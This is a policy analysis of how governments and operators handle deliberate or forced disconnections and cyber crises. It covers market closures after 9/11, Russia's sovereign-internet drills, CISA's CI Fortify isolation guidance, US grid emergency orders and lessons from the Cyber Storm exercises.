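US stock markets closed for four trading days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The New York Stock Exchange's trading floor was intact, but the attacks had destroyed brokers' offices and cut telephone and data lines across lower Manhattan. Exchanges and brokers tested their connections over the weekend, and the markets reopened on Monday, September 17. The Dow Jones index fell by about 7 percent that day, and the systems handled a record volume of trading.

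Trading in US government bonds resumed sooner, on 13 September, and the results were worse. The Bank of New York, one of two banks that settled most of these trades, had lost much of its communications. Firms could agree on trades but often couldn't deliver the bonds. Failed deliveries rose from under $2 billion a day in early September to about $190 billion in mid-September. One failure caused others, because a firm that hadn't received a bond couldn't pass it on. On 4 October, the Treasury sold additional ten-year notes to relieve the shortage. This is the best real-world evidence that a market shouldn't reopen just because people can trade.

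Hurricane Sandy closed the stock markets for two days, on 29 and 30 October 2012. The New York Stock Exchange first announced that it would use its backup plan, which was to close the floor and trade only electronically. But brokers worried about the safety of their staff and about procedures that many of them had never tested, and the exchange dropped the plan late on Sunday night. Regulators later required exchanges to include their most important members in tests of backup plans. The storm also flooded a DTCC vault containing more than a million paper certificates, but DTCC had an electronic inventory of them, so the record of who owned them was not lost.

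Nobody had tampered with the records in either case. The stock markets still took four trading days to reopen in 2001, so the simulated two-day recovery looks quick. SIFMA says the lessons of Sandy have since led to better backup power and more widely spread data centers. Those investments would help in another hurricane, but they wouldn't help firms work out which of two conflicting records is correct.

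### The G7 agreement of October 2026

France led the first G7 exercise of this kind in 2019. After the latest one, on 18 May 2026, the countries adopted a long-term strategy to hold such exercises more often, according to the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). The announcement says the exercise tested improvements identified in earlier ones, but it doesn't describe those improvements or say whether they worked.

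A day later, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors in Paris agreed to exchange more information about advanced AI models. The Financial Services Agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026) cites Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of what prompted the agreement. In August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, wrote to the G20 countries about AI-enabled hacking. He urged them to make sure they could restore critical parts of the system, according to Brownell's *AI-enabled hacks could wreak havoc on the financial system, international watchdog warns* (2026).

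The G7 ministers met again in Bangkok on 15 October and agreed to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, who announced the decision, told a press conference the next day that it was a big step forward and that the exercises would take place "at the G7 and elsewhere", according to the finance ministry's record, quoted in 春夏冬 (2026), *片山財務相、バンコクのG20に「ほぼ全員が本人出席、意味あった」 第2次補正は「予断持てず」*. The ministry had not posted the meeting's joint statement by 18 October.

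A Japanese official told reporters that G7 finance authorities will simulate AI-driven cyberattacks, test whether their existing protocols work, and use the results to revise their manuals, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*. The accounts give no date or scenario. ABC Color's *La ministra de Finanzas de Japón dice que el G7 hará ejercicios* (2026) links the announcement to a wave of cyberattacks on Japanese companies, though nobody had confirmed that the attackers used AI.

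AI may not change these steps much, but it could leave less time for the first decision if an attacker can alter records at several firms at once. A tabletop for officials could test how quickly they would agree to close a market. It would be less suited to testing reconciliation, which depends on brokers, banks and clearinghouses. The official said that private institutions could take part, depending on the simulation.

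## Deliberate disconnection: Russia's internet tests and planned isolation of infrastructure

US stock exchanges closed after September 11 because the attacks had cut their members' telephone lines. A government can also order a disconnection while everything still works, for example to keep an intruder away from a power station or to stop people from reading foreign news.

An ordered disconnection has some advantages over an accidental failure. Someone chooses the moment, so staff can save data, warn customers and drive to the right substations first. The equipment on both sides still works, so in principle they can reverse the disconnection quickly. But someone has to justify the damage, which nobody has to do after a storm. If a minister cuts off a city to prevent an attack, the harm is obvious at once because shops can't take cards, and if no attack follows, it is hard to prove that the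 order prevented one.

Russia has rehearsed deliberate disconnection on the largest scale, by testing whether its part of the internet can work without the rest. In 2026, CISA began asking American utilities to prepare for a narrower disconnection, in which they would cut their control systems off from outside networks while continuing to supply power or water.

### What it takes to separate a country's internet

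The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and traffic follows these announcements, called routes. A government that wants to cut its country off has to control every cross-border link, because traffic can leak out through a small provider that keeps its own link. Closing the border can also break connections inside the country, because two domestic networks may exchange their traffic in a foreign city to save money.

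Computers then have to find each other through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as yandex.ru into numerical addresses. A lookup with no stored results starts at a root server, which points to the servers for .ru, which point to the site's own DNS servers. Xataka On's *Russia Has a New, Digital Iron Curtain* notes that several organizations manage this system, with root servers outside Russia. An isolated Russia would need its own copy of the root directory, and every provider would have to use it. Otherwise, most people would soon be unable to open a website even if it was running normally in a Moscow data center.

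Most governments would rather block some traffic than all of it. To block traffic selectively, internet providers install deep packet inspection equipment, which examines passing data to identify the site or app it belongs to. The same equipment can enforce a national emergency plan as easily as an ordinary ban on one website.

People also need domestic services to replace the foreign ones. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2023) points out that Russia has its own search engines, messaging apps and social networks. But a Russian shop's website may still load its maps or login page from a foreign company, and the owner may not find out until the connection fails.

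### The 2019 law and who gives the order

CCDCOE's *Russia's sovereign internet (2019 onward)* describes the "sovereign internet" law as a set of amendments that let the state manage telecommunications networks centrally, including cross-border traffic. Providers must install filtering equipment that the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, can control remotely. The law's official purpose is to protect Russia against foreign countries cutting it off. TechCentral reports that Russia presented the law as a response to the "aggressive nature" of US cybersecurity strategy.

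The law allows Roskomnadzor, which is also the country's main internet censor, to take over management of the network when its stability, security or integrity is threatened, and the government defines those threats. Roskomnadzor can then tell providers how to route traffic or use the filtering equipment to reroute it directly, without going to court.

It is harder to tell who ordered the mobile internet shutdowns that became common in 2025. That November, regional authorities in Ulyanovsk began a permanent shutdown around sensitive government and military sites. The European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) cites reports that the federal authorities had ordered it.

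### The tests and what people outside the government saw

In July 2014, five years before the law, the communications ministry and the security agencies held an exercise on what would happen if Russia lost its foreign connections. Officials published very little about it. The table covers the main events since then and separates official claims from other evidence.

| Date | Type | Official account | Network measurements | Reports from users and firms |
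|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Drill | Successful | None found | No user reports of a disconnection |
| 15 June–15 July 2021 | Drill | No official results at the time | None found | Unnamed industry sources called it a provisional success |
| Early July 2023 | Drill | Successful | None found | Outages, including in railway communications |
| 6–7 December 2024 | Regional drill on live networks | Test of replacement infrastructure in Dagestan | Disruption of about 24 hours in Dagestan | Foreign and some Russian services failed in three regions |
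| Since May 2025 | Working restriction | Defence against drones | 30.5% of mobile sessions in central Russia unrestricted in July 2026 | Couriers stopped and card terminals failed in central Moscow |

CCDCOE is probably exaggerating when it says that Russia "unplugged" its network in December 2019. In an article circulated by Rijksoverheid, the Dutch government's website, internet censorship researcher Leonid Evdokimov said that no user reports confirmed a disconnection. The Russian ministry said ordinary users had noticed nothing, but that would also be true if the engineers had worked only on a few separate test lines.

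The law requires a drill at least once a year, but the authorities skipped 2020 because of the pandemic. Reuters' *Russia disconnected from global internet in tests* (2021) cited a report in the Russian business daily RBC that the country had managed to disconnect during the next round. All the major telecommunications companies took part. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia successfully disconnected from World Wide Web in tests*, one RBC source said the drill tested physical disconnection, while another said it tested whether the network could withstand outside interference. A third said that nobody had evaluated the official results yet. The month-long round presumably consisted of short or partial trials, because millions of people would have noticed if Russia had lost all its foreign links for a month.

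The 2023 drill was brief and took place before dawn, when few people would be affected. It still caused outages, and Scientific American's *Russia Is Trying to Leave the Internet and Build Its Own* concluded that it had seemingly failed. StrategyPage reported interference with the railways' nationwide communications. Roskomnadzor nevertheless called the exercise successful and wouldn't say what it was for, according to an article archived by News Sniffer. Without a stated objective, that claim is hard to assess. If Roskomnadzor wanted to find out what would break, a drill that disrupted the railways was a success. One telecom executive compared the drill to testing a bulletproof vest by putting it on a mannequin and shooting at it.

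The evidence for December 2024 is much better. The Record's *Russia disrupts internet access in multiple regions to test 'sovereign internet'* reports that NetBlocks, a group that monitors connectivity, recorded nearly 24 hours of disruption in Dagestan. Roskomnadzor confirmed a test there. Tom's Guide's *Russia disrupts internet connection across several regions* reports that users in neighbouring Chechnya and Ingushetia had problems too. They couldn't reach YouTube or Google even through a VPN, a service that normally gets around blocks, and some couldn't reach Yandex, Russia's own search company.

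The problem with Yandex is the most useful finding of the test, because Yandex is the sort of domestic service meant to replace Google. The cause isn't clear. The filters may have blocked too much, or Yandex may have depended on something abroad. Yandex's data centers in the rest of Russia could still reach foreign servers. A national disconnection would cut those links too, and a test in one region can't show what would fail then.

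Global Voices' *Shutting down the net* (2025) interprets the outages of 14 and 15 January 2025 as another, larger demonstration of the same power. That is possible, but a deliberate outage and one caused by a mistake with the filtering equipment look much the same to users.

### From drills to everyday restrictions

Since May 2025, Russian authorities have regularly shut down mobile internet across the country. Carnegie Politika (2025) counted an average of 2,000 shutdowns a month, which exceeds the total for the rest of the world in all of 2024. According to Global Voices' *Inside-net* (2025), 54 regions reported shutdowns on 27 September 2025. These shutdowns are operational measures rather than tests, and officials say they are meant to hinder Ukrainian drones that use mobile networks to navigate.

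Thirty of those regions also used a "white list" of approved sites and apps that stay available while the rest of the mobile internet is off. The Digital Development Ministry and the operators had agreed on the system that August. Meduza's *Russia prepares 'white list' of essential services to keep online* (2025) reports that online marketplaces, delivery services and taxi apps were supposed to run at normal speed. The ministry also said automated connections between machines would continue, so cash machines would keep working.

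This is a priority list made in advance, and the basic idea is sensible whether a government is shutting down mobile networks or AI systems. Officials who have to choose among thousands of services on the day will overlook important ones while the owners of the others ask for exemptions.

Russian officials overlooked some important services when they drew up the white lists. The early lists contained government websites and the portal for public services. Meduza's *Russia adds propagandist Vladimir Solovyov's channel to white list of sites* (2026) reports that the ministry did not add LizaAlert, which organizes searches for missing people, or two chains of private clinics until April 2026. The same update included a pizza chain, an online cinema and the channel of Solovyov, a pro-Kremlin presenter.

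The system also didn't prevent serious disruption. In early March 2026, mobile internet went down in central Moscow. Couriers stopped working, and bank terminals in cafes and shops failed, according to *Kremlin Tests Out Its 'Nuclear Option' for the Internet in Russia* (Zair-Bek, 2026). The ministry had planned for such terminals to stay connected. Perhaps the exemptions were incomplete or nobody had activated them in that part of the city. A card terminal has to reach its bank, which has to reach a payment network. A courier's app may need a map, a login service and notifications that pass through Apple or Google. Listing the delivery company's website doesn't help if one of these is missing.

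Oliynyk (2026), in *Russia continues to restrict mobile internet, introduces website "whitelists"*, reports that on 14 March operators began texting people around Moscow about "temporary difficulties", and on 18 March they began texting people in the city itself. City residents therefore got the warning at least a week after the center first lost service. The authorities made little use of advance warning, which is one of the few advantages of an ordered disconnection.

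*Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026) cites data from the monitoring company Vigo showing that, by July, less than a third of mobile sessions in central Russia ran without restrictions. These restrictions probably reveal more about living with a disconnection than all the official drills together, because they last long enough for people to run out of workarounds. But they aren't a full test of a separate Russian internet, because they mainly affect mobile phones and many people can still use a fixed line at home.

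### CI Fortify: isolating a utility that keeps running

CISA launched its CI Fortify program on 5 May 2026. The program is based on the assumption that attackers will already have some access to a utility's control systems when a conflict begins, and that the utility can't count on telephone, internet or suppliers, according to POWER's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*. The utility is supposed to disconnect its control systems from everything else and keep serving its most important customers. This isolation could last weeks to months, according to CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate 'weeks to months' in isolation*.

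Operators plan this by working backwards from those customers. A July guide from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber agency, and its international partners explains the steps. A power company first identifies customers such as military bases and emergency services, and decides how many megawatts they need. It then works out the smallest set of systems that can deliver that power, records every connection between those systems and other networks, and builds points where staff can cut those connections.

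This priority list is harder to apply in some industries than others. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told reporters that energy and transport companies can choose one customer or cargo over another, but water systems aren't necessarily designed to do so.

The guide recommends disconnecting in stages and deciding in advance what will trigger each one. Its example is a fictional power transmission company that would:

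1. stop remote workers from reaching the control systems;
2. stop remote access from the company's own offices;
3. cut all connections between the control systems and other networks;
4. cut the less important links to other companies' control systems;
5. isolate the control systems completely.

The first step causes little disruption, so a company can take it on a vague warning. The last two are much more serious because neighbouring utilities lose data they use to run their own grids, and staff have to switch to manual operation. CISA tells operators to decide when to isolate by following its guidance and that of the federal agency responsible for their sector, according to TechTarget's *CISA launches critical infrastructure cyber resilience initiative*. Waiting for this advice may delay isolation too long, but a utility that acts alone may cause trouble for neighbours that see no reason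 to disconnect.

Hidden dependencies are the main technical difficulty, as they were in Russia. Control systems often share login servers, DNS, clocks or backup storage with the office network. Some software cannot be reinstalled without contacting a licensing server. An isolated system may seem fine for the first hour but stop working after a week, when a certificate expires or a damaged computer needs replacing.

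Isolation also creates security problems. Systems miss their software updates, and staff have to carry files in on USB sticks, which may be infected. Isolation cuts an intruder's remote connection, but malicious software already inside the system would still run if it had a timer. Some operators can't isolate completely because their sites are hundreds of kilometres apart and depend on a telephone company's lines. The guide recommends that they treat those lines as hostile and encrypt everything they send.

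### Has the rehearsal started?

By the May launch of CI Fortify, CISA had started pilot assessments with companies it didn't name. In June it opened a monthly online forum where operators describe their own exercises, including "Day Without SCADA" scenarios, according to NATA's *CISA Opens CI Fortify Technical Exchange Group* (2026). Officials said on 21 September that they were still assessing whether organizations could isolate and recover.

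The tabletop program is further behind. According to MeriTalk, Andersen said on 13 October that it was "getting ready to launch" but gave no date. Searches through the end of November found no report that it had started. In its new strategy, released on 26 October, CISA promises to modernize exercises. The agency has 180 days to say how it will carry the strategy out (MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*).

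A tabletop exercise could settle who can order the third step overnight, but it wouldn't reveal that the control room's logins depend on a server in the office building. Matthew Rogers, a control-systems expert at CISA, similarly said in MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* that short, isolated tests can look fine, but "until you test it for real on your whole system, you just don't know". The July guide also recommends testing all vital systems, because testing only some may miss dependencies. No public account describes a utility running such a test for weeks or months.

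### Protection or censorship

Both governments are preparing to cut connections on purpose, but CI Fortify isolates the machines that run a power station or waterworks, while Russia isolates its citizens. Under CI Fortify, the operator disconnects the machines, and if this works, the most important customers notice very little. In Russia, citizens can't refuse the limits the state sets on what they can reach.

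Critics see the Russian system mainly as a tool of censorship. *The Great Russian Firewall* (2025), from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, connects the shutdowns to a long effort to restrict what Russians can read and to replace foreign platforms. A later OSW analysis, *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026), says that Max, the messaging app the government promotes, uses spyware to monitor its users. Zair-Bek calls the approved lists the state's "Plan B" for an existential threat. In his view, its "Plan A" is to tighten control without seriously harming the economy.

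The official explanation, that the shutdowns defend against drones, has some basis. Drones do attack Russian factories and oil facilities, and a shutdown around a military site in Ulyanovsk could make an attack harder. But drone defence explains the approved lists less well. In Belgorod in November 2025, phones still showed a 4G signal and Yandex worked, but Google didn't, according to Kohanets in *Russian Belgorod, Rostov Switch to "Whitelist" Mobile Internet, Allow Only Kremlin-Approved Sites*. A drone that only needs signals from the towers to find its position could still use them. The list would hinder a drone that sends video or receives commands over the internet, but that doesn't explain why a propagandist's channel is exempt. Defence may well have been the original reason for many of the shutdowns, and officials may now be less willing to end them because they also help with censorship.

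Opposition extends beyond activists. OSW reports that business circles and the government's own economic officials worry about the cost, and that propaganda officials fear losing their audience abroad. These groups could press for clear rules on when a shutdown must end. The American plans have a different motive but a similar gap. The July guide calls for operators to set a trigger for each step into isolation, but it contains little about reconnecting beyond a list of some of the risks. CISA is still working on its recovery guidance.

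## Who may order what: coordination between operators and governments

CI Fortify relies on persuasion because CISA, which can give binding directives to federal civilian agencies, has no general power to make a private utility disconnect its control systems. The president and the energy secretary can acquire such a power in an extreme emergency, but they know far less about the equipment than the utility does. In a large attack, the people who know the facts, have the authority and can reach the breakers may therefore all work for different organizations. Cyber Storm and GridEx have tested how well these people make contact with each other.

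### From the control room to the president

Suppose breakers start opening at several of a utility's substations and nobody in the control room has touched them. The utility owns the equipment and has almost all the information. Its operators don't need permission to send out crews or to disconnect the control center from the office network.

A reliability coordinator, such as PJM, monitors the grid across a wide area. Under NERC's standards, it can order a utility to reduce the flow on a line or disconnect customers, and the utility must comply unless that would be unsafe, damage equipment or break the law. This is probably the most useful legal authority anyone has in the first hour of a crisis, and no politician has to approve its use.

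The utility also has to report the attack. NERC's standards give it one hour to notify the E-ISAC and CISA, but the hour starts only when the utility decides that it has a reportable cyber incident, which can take a while. In the Cyber Storm VI scenario, a flaw in a widely used microprocessor stopped cars from starting and made factory robots fail. Many of the first signs didn't point to a cyberattack, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm VI*, and some organizations took longer than expected to alert their specialists.

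The E-ISAC can see whether other utilities are reporting the same thing, but it owns no breakers and can't give anyone orders. CISA can compare the report with others from water or telephone companies. Under PPD-41, a 2016 presidential directive, CISA leads efforts to help victims, the FBI leads the pursuit of the attackers, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence work. The directive generally leaves private companies in charge of their own response.

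If the attack looks serious enough, the agencies discuss it in the Cyber Response Group, which the National Security Council runs. This group can recommend setting up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to coordinate federal work on that incident. Each agency in the coordination group keeps control of its own staff, and nobody in the group gains power over the utility.

The last step is for the president to decide whether to declare a grid security emergency. A declaration lets the energy secretary issue binding orders, which then have to reach the control room where the trouble started.

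| Who | Information | Legal authority | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Readings and crews' reports from its own grid | Runs its own systems, within safety and reliability rules | Owns the lines and substations |
| Reliability coordinator | State of the grid across a region | Can instruct utilities | A control center, but usually no substations |
| E-ISAC | Reports from many utilities | None over utilities | None on the grid |
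| CISA and FBI | Reports from many sectors, criminal evidence | CISA can offer help; the FBI can investigate | None on the grid |
| Federal coordination group | Combined view of the agencies | Coordinates agencies, with no new powers over companies | None on the grid |
| President and energy secretary | Summaries from everyone else | Emergency declaration and binding orders | Only the lines of federal power agencies, such as Bonneville in the Northwest |

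By the time the president decides, several organizations have summarized the utility's readings, and they may have left out a detail that matters to an engineer.

### Grid security emergency orders

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015. It defines a grid security emergency as a cyber or physical attack, or a solar storm, that seriously harms the reliability of critical parts of the grid, or the imminent danger of one. The president has to declare the emergency in writing and inform Congress. The energy secretary can then order emergency measures without notice or a hearing.

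Once the president has declared a grid security emergency in a written finding, section 215A of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary issue orders to NERC, its regional bodies, or any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure in the United States. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it only if the president issues another written finding. An older power, in section 202(c) of the same act, lets the secretary act without a presidential declaration to order a power station to keep running, but section 215A allows a wider range of measures.

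No president had declared a grid security emergency by the end of 2024, so the orders that such a declaration allows have been tried only in exercises. On Plum Island in 2018, players had to carry out an order to keep one building supplied with power. The executive tabletops of GridEx V and VI raised questions about drafting orders, consultation, cost recovery, liability and the effects on Canada.

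The secretary can draft an order that specifies a result, such as keeping a naval base supplied, or a method, such as closing a particular breaker. Specifying a result is usually safer because operators know which lines can carry the load, but it still has side effects. Suppose, for illustration, that customers in an area want 1,000 MW and only 900 MW is available. If the operator spreads the shortage evenly, everyone loses 10 percent. If an order protects a base and its surroundings that use 300 MW, the other customers lose 100 of their 700 MW, or about 14 percent. A second order protecting another 200 MW raises that to 20 percent. Each order may be reasonable, but someone has to work out their combined effect, which is hard to do in an emergency when officials are writing the text from scratch. They could prepare templates beforehand, and could do the same for an order to halt AI systems.

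Consultation is the obvious way to catch such mistakes. The act tells the secretary to consult the industry, FERC and the governments of Canada and Mexico as far as practicable. The industry side includes the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, a group of utility chief executives that deals with the federal government. The words "as far as practicable" are sensible, because a broken phone line shouldn't delay an urgent order, but they also let a secretary in a hurry skip a call that would have revealed an overloaded line.

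Who pays for an emergency order depends on whom it protects. If a utility takes measures for a designated military site, the site has to pay the full extra cost. Otherwise, FERC must create a way for companies to recover substantial costs that were prudent and that their ordinary prices don't cover. A company in this position has to spend the money first and justify it afterwards. A large company can probably wait to be repaid, but this may be difficult for a small one that has to buy fuel at emergency prices.

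Section 215A also protects a company that breaks a reliability standard because it obeyed an order, but it contains much less about lawsuits from customers. A factory that loses a week's production because the secretary ordered its power cut to protect others would probably want to sue, and the utility's lawyers will have considered that before the operators cut the power.

The orders apply only within the United States, but electricity flows across the border with Canada. An order to keep electricity in Michigan could leave Ontario short, and the secretary couldn't compel an Ontario utility to make up the difference. Canada's provinces regulate most of its electricity, so a call between the two federal governments might not reach the officials who can act.

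### What GridEx VIII asked governments to do

The 2025 exercise produced several recommendations on government roles, which ThreatBeat reprinted in *Energy under threat, NERC says*. NERC wants US and Canadian military sites to work with the industry on a shared understanding of which electricity supplies they depend on and what threatens those supplies. A utility can't prioritize a base if it doesn't know how much power the base needs or how long its generators last. But a base commander may regard that information as secret because it would also help an attacker.

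NERC recommends that the federal governments and the industry identify technology that utilities can legally use against drones, and that the governments clarify what help they can offer. Because utilities can't lawfully stop a drone in flight, the search for technology may lead mostly to better detection, so clarifying the governments' help seems more important.

NERC also wants reliability coordinators and the coordinating council to improve their communication so that it holds up in a large emergency. The chief executives on the council talk to cabinet officials, while the coordinators know what the grid can do. Poor communication between them is dangerous because the executives could promise the energy secretary that a city will have power by evening when the coordinator is about to disconnect it to save the rest of the region. The secretary might then announce the promise before anyone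 discovers the conflict.

The American Public Power Association says the report's recommendations are meant to inform the industry and its government partners. NERC can enforce its standards against a utility, but it can only advise an army base or a federal department.

### Deciding how bad it is

US agencies rate cyber incidents on a common six-level scale. Incidents at level 3 or above count as "significant", which is the threshold for forming a coordination group.

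| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Baseline | White | Unconfirmed or of no consequence |
| 1 Low | Green | Unlikely to affect public safety, security or the economy |
| 2 Medium | Yellow | May affect them |
| 3 High | Orange | Likely to have a demonstrable effect |
| 4 Severe | Red | Likely to have a significant effect |
| 5 Emergency | Black | Imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or people's lives |

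CISA has a scoring system to make these ratings consistent. Assessors answer questions about the incident, for example how badly it has disrupted services and how hard recovery will be. Each answer has a score and each category a weight. The system adds up the weighted scores and converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100:

Score = 100 × (total − lowest possible total) ÷ (highest possible total − lowest possible total)

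If the total were 70 and the possible totals ran from 10 to 90, the score would be 100 × 60 ÷ 80 = 75. The score determines the colour.

In Cyber Storm IX, CISA and other agencies rated the attack on food companies orange. CISA reports that the Cyber Response Group thought it should realistically be red because of its size. Some important agencies gave no input because they lacked the staff, and CISA worried that a real crisis could stretch them in the same way.

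The disagreement made little practical difference, since both colours are above the threshold and the group recommended a coordination group anyway. A split between yellow and orange would have been more serious, and would be more likely early in an attack, when only a few companies have reported.

Newsweek's November 2026 account of US plans for a "black"-level attack uses the official name of the top level. The president would still need a law such as section 215A to give orders to utilities, because the designation itself grants no legal power.

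### The plan that companies hardly used

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan is meant to turn all this into a working procedure. Cyber Storm III tested the first version in 2010, along with the government's new round-the-clock cyber center. The Department of Homeland Security concluded that the framework was sound but that the roles and procedures needed more work. In those years, government and industry staff met regularly in the coordination group to discuss problems and keep a common view of events.

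The government rewrote the plan in December 2016 and removed companies' direct route into the coordination group. Cyber Storm VI tested the new version 16 months later, and many companies asked whether the government would contact them at all during an attack. CISA found that players outside the federal agencies mostly relied on their own plans. Some companies thought they could have helped the government if they had known what it needed.

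In Cyber Storm VIII, in 2022, the plan still had little influence on how companies responded. They pointed out that it was older than CISA and didn't fully explain how CISA and the FBI divide the work. It was more useful to state governments, which used it as a model for their own plans, but it didn't tell them what kind of federal help to expect.

The coordination group has been hard to rehearse as well, because three days of play leave little time for it.

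| Exercise | What happened to the coordination group | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Storm VI, 2018 | Officials proposed members, but time ran out and a real incident intervened | What the group would expect from the agencies responsible for each sector |
| Cyber Storm VIII, 2022 | The group formed and held several conference calls a day | How it would work alongside a second group handling another crisis |
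| Cyber Storm IX, 2024 | The agencies activated it only notionally | What the government would do once it had formed |

The 2022 result is the most encouraging because, according to CISA, it was the first time in the series that the players' own decisions led the group to form. Another coordination group was handling real events that same week, so the question in the last column was a practical one. But the exercise didn't test how the two groups would coordinate.

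Cyber Storm VIII also exposed a gap below the federal level. The leaders of the ISACs have a national council, which is supposed to hold calls with CISA when an attack spreads across sectors. The council's analysts started working together during the exercise, but the calls were limited because nobody had defined when the leaders should contact the government.

Congress requires CISA to update the plan every two years. CISA published a draft for public comment in December 2024, but the 2016 version was still the official plan well into 2025. Players in Cyber Storm IX were therefore testing a plan that CISA was expected to replace, and some of their complaints may not apply to the new version.

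### Why information gets stuck

In Cyber Storm IX, some ISACs complained that when they passed sensitive information from one member to the government, the government asked them not to share it with their other members. An ISAC exists to warn its members, so an experience like that gives it a reason to warn them before telling the government.

Much of the delay came from choosing labels under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which range from TLP:RED to TLP:CLEAR and set how widely a document may be shared. Even federal players agreed that they had spent too long choosing them, often for material that was already public or had come from a company. Staff at companies and state agencies who held security clearances still couldn't get classified information, and they attributed this to a lack of trust.

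Officials had done better in 2018, when intelligence agencies gave companies useful background on the attackers as well as the usual technical clues. In 2022, CISA again reported successful releases but also complaints about speed. As the attack grew, players often didn't know its extent and watched the simulated social media for information, though a real attacker could also post on social media.

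Companies also withhold information. CISA found that they saw no clear reward for reporting an attack and no penalty for keeping quiet, while their lawyers worried about lawsuits and reputation. Players who did report got no follow-up. They suggested that even a personal acknowledgement would encourage people to report sooner and in more detail.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses the lawyers' worry by protecting companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack according to its rules. Congress let the law lapse on 30 September 2025, then revived it that November with an expiry date of 30 January 2026. Because extensions are so short, a company lawyer has to check whether the protection is in force before releasing anything, which takes time during an attack. Under a separate 2022 law, CISA must write a rule requiring infrastructure companies to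 report major incidents within 72 hours. The rule wasn't in force during Cyber Storm IX, so the exercise tested voluntary habits more than legal duties.

Information moved best between people who already knew each other. In Cyber Storm VI, drug manufacturers used the health sector's ISAC and car makers used their own, while liaison officers at the government's cyber center passed information between sectors. Organizations outside any ISAC had to rely on suppliers, the police or friends in the industry. Countries had the same problem in Cyber Storm IX. The 12 nations told each other roughly what was happening but shared too little technical detail to understand the whole campaign, and it was unclear which CISA office foreign partners should call first.

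### The European version

The European Union has even less power to give orders than the US government, because national governments remain responsible for their own security. Its 2025 Cyber Blueprint therefore mostly sets out who talks to whom. National response teams exchange technical details in one network. Senior officials from the national cyber authorities use a second network, EU-CyCLONe, to assess the wider effects. If the crisis needs political decisions, ministers and ambassadors take it up in the Council of the EU.

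Cyber Europe 2026 tested this arrangement with attacks on rail and maritime networks, a good test because trains and ships cross borders. A port authority in one country might see only a failed booking system, while the railway in the next country sees freight piling up. The national teams have to work out that the two problems are connected before the officials above them can decide anything.

The exercise also tested the Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security companies that can help a country when its own teams can't cope. The country has to ask for help, and someone then has to decide whose request comes first. That decision is harder when many requests arrive at once, because the same companies probably have contracts with many of the victims. The accounts published in June describe what the exercise covered, but not how long a request took or whether the responders could get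 into a victim's systems quickly. Other governments would need those results to judge whether the Reserve works.

### One federal lead, or operators in charge?

Incident reporting gives players good grounds for wanting a single federal lead. In Cyber Storm IX, a state government whose agencies all came under attack might have had to report to the Treasury about its tax department, to the health department about its health agency, and to two more departments about its transport systems. Participants wanted to send a short first report to one agency, which would pass it on, and fuller reports to the others later. They thought CISA was the logical choice.

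CISA itself wrote the document that says this. The FBI was also short of resources for the exercise, so players had less chance to see how well it would have handled their reports. More importantly, the participants were asking for one place to report to, not for CISA to tell a utility which breaker to open.

The main argument for leaving such decisions to operators is that they have the knowledge to make them. In Cyber Storm IX, most federal agencies responsible for a sector lacked the expertise and staff to coordinate a technical response. The exercise focused on food, and CISA names the Defense Department's work with its suppliers as an exception, so this may not be true of the Energy Department. Still, the finding casts doubt on any plan that expects every department to direct repairs in its own sector.

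During Cyber Storm VI, some company leaders changed their response because of customer complaints and press coverage, and discussions about the brand delayed technical work. CISA passed on the players' advice to keep those discussions separate from the technical work. A cabinet secretary would face much stronger public pressure and would be further from the equipment.

Operators can't see everything, however. In the same exercise, some companies focused so much on their own problems that they missed similar attacks on others in their industry. The companies in Cyber Storm VIII all regained control of their systems by the end, but this doesn't prove they could manage, because the storyline ended that way.

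It seems most sensible for government to decide who gets scarce power, such as a naval base or a children's hospital, and for operators to decide how to deliver it, including which breakers to switch. Section 215A permits that division but doesn't require it, because the Secretary of Energy can order whatever measures seem necessary. A good test would be to send a control room an order that its operators consider dangerous and see whom they call, how long it takes to get the order changed, and what they do in the meantime. GridEx would have to bring its operators and executives together on the same day to try this.

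## Communications that work when normal networks fail

Operators can challenge a dangerous order only if they can reach whoever issued it, and a large cyberattack may make the usual channels unusable. Response plans therefore call for out-of-band communications, meaning channels that do not depend on the networks or accounts the incident may have disabled or compromised.

Desk phones at many companies now run over the same office network as email, so ransomware that shuts down the network can disable both. The list of emergency numbers may also be on a file server that nobody can open.

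A network that still works can be worse than one that has failed, because the intruder may be listening. Microsoft reported in 2022 that the extortion group Lapsus$ had joined its victims' crisis calls and read their internal chats to learn how they planned to respond. The attackers in Cyber Storm IX had made themselves administrators in the cloud, where many companies keep their email, so if a player emailed colleagues a plan to lock the attackers out, the attackers might have read it too.

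Login systems are easier to overlook. Most large companies let staff sign in to everything with one account, so if the login service fails, staff can't open applications that are still working. A fault in a core authentication configuration caused a Microsoft 365 outage from 31 August to 3 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Office Workers Cut Off From Email and Chat as Microsoft Teams Falters*.

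### How a PACE plan works

A PACE plan, a format that civilian organizations borrowed from the US military, ranks four channels: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. A utility might normally talk to its reliability coordinator over a dedicated hotline. If the hotline fails, the utility switches to mobile phones, then satellite phones, and finally radio.

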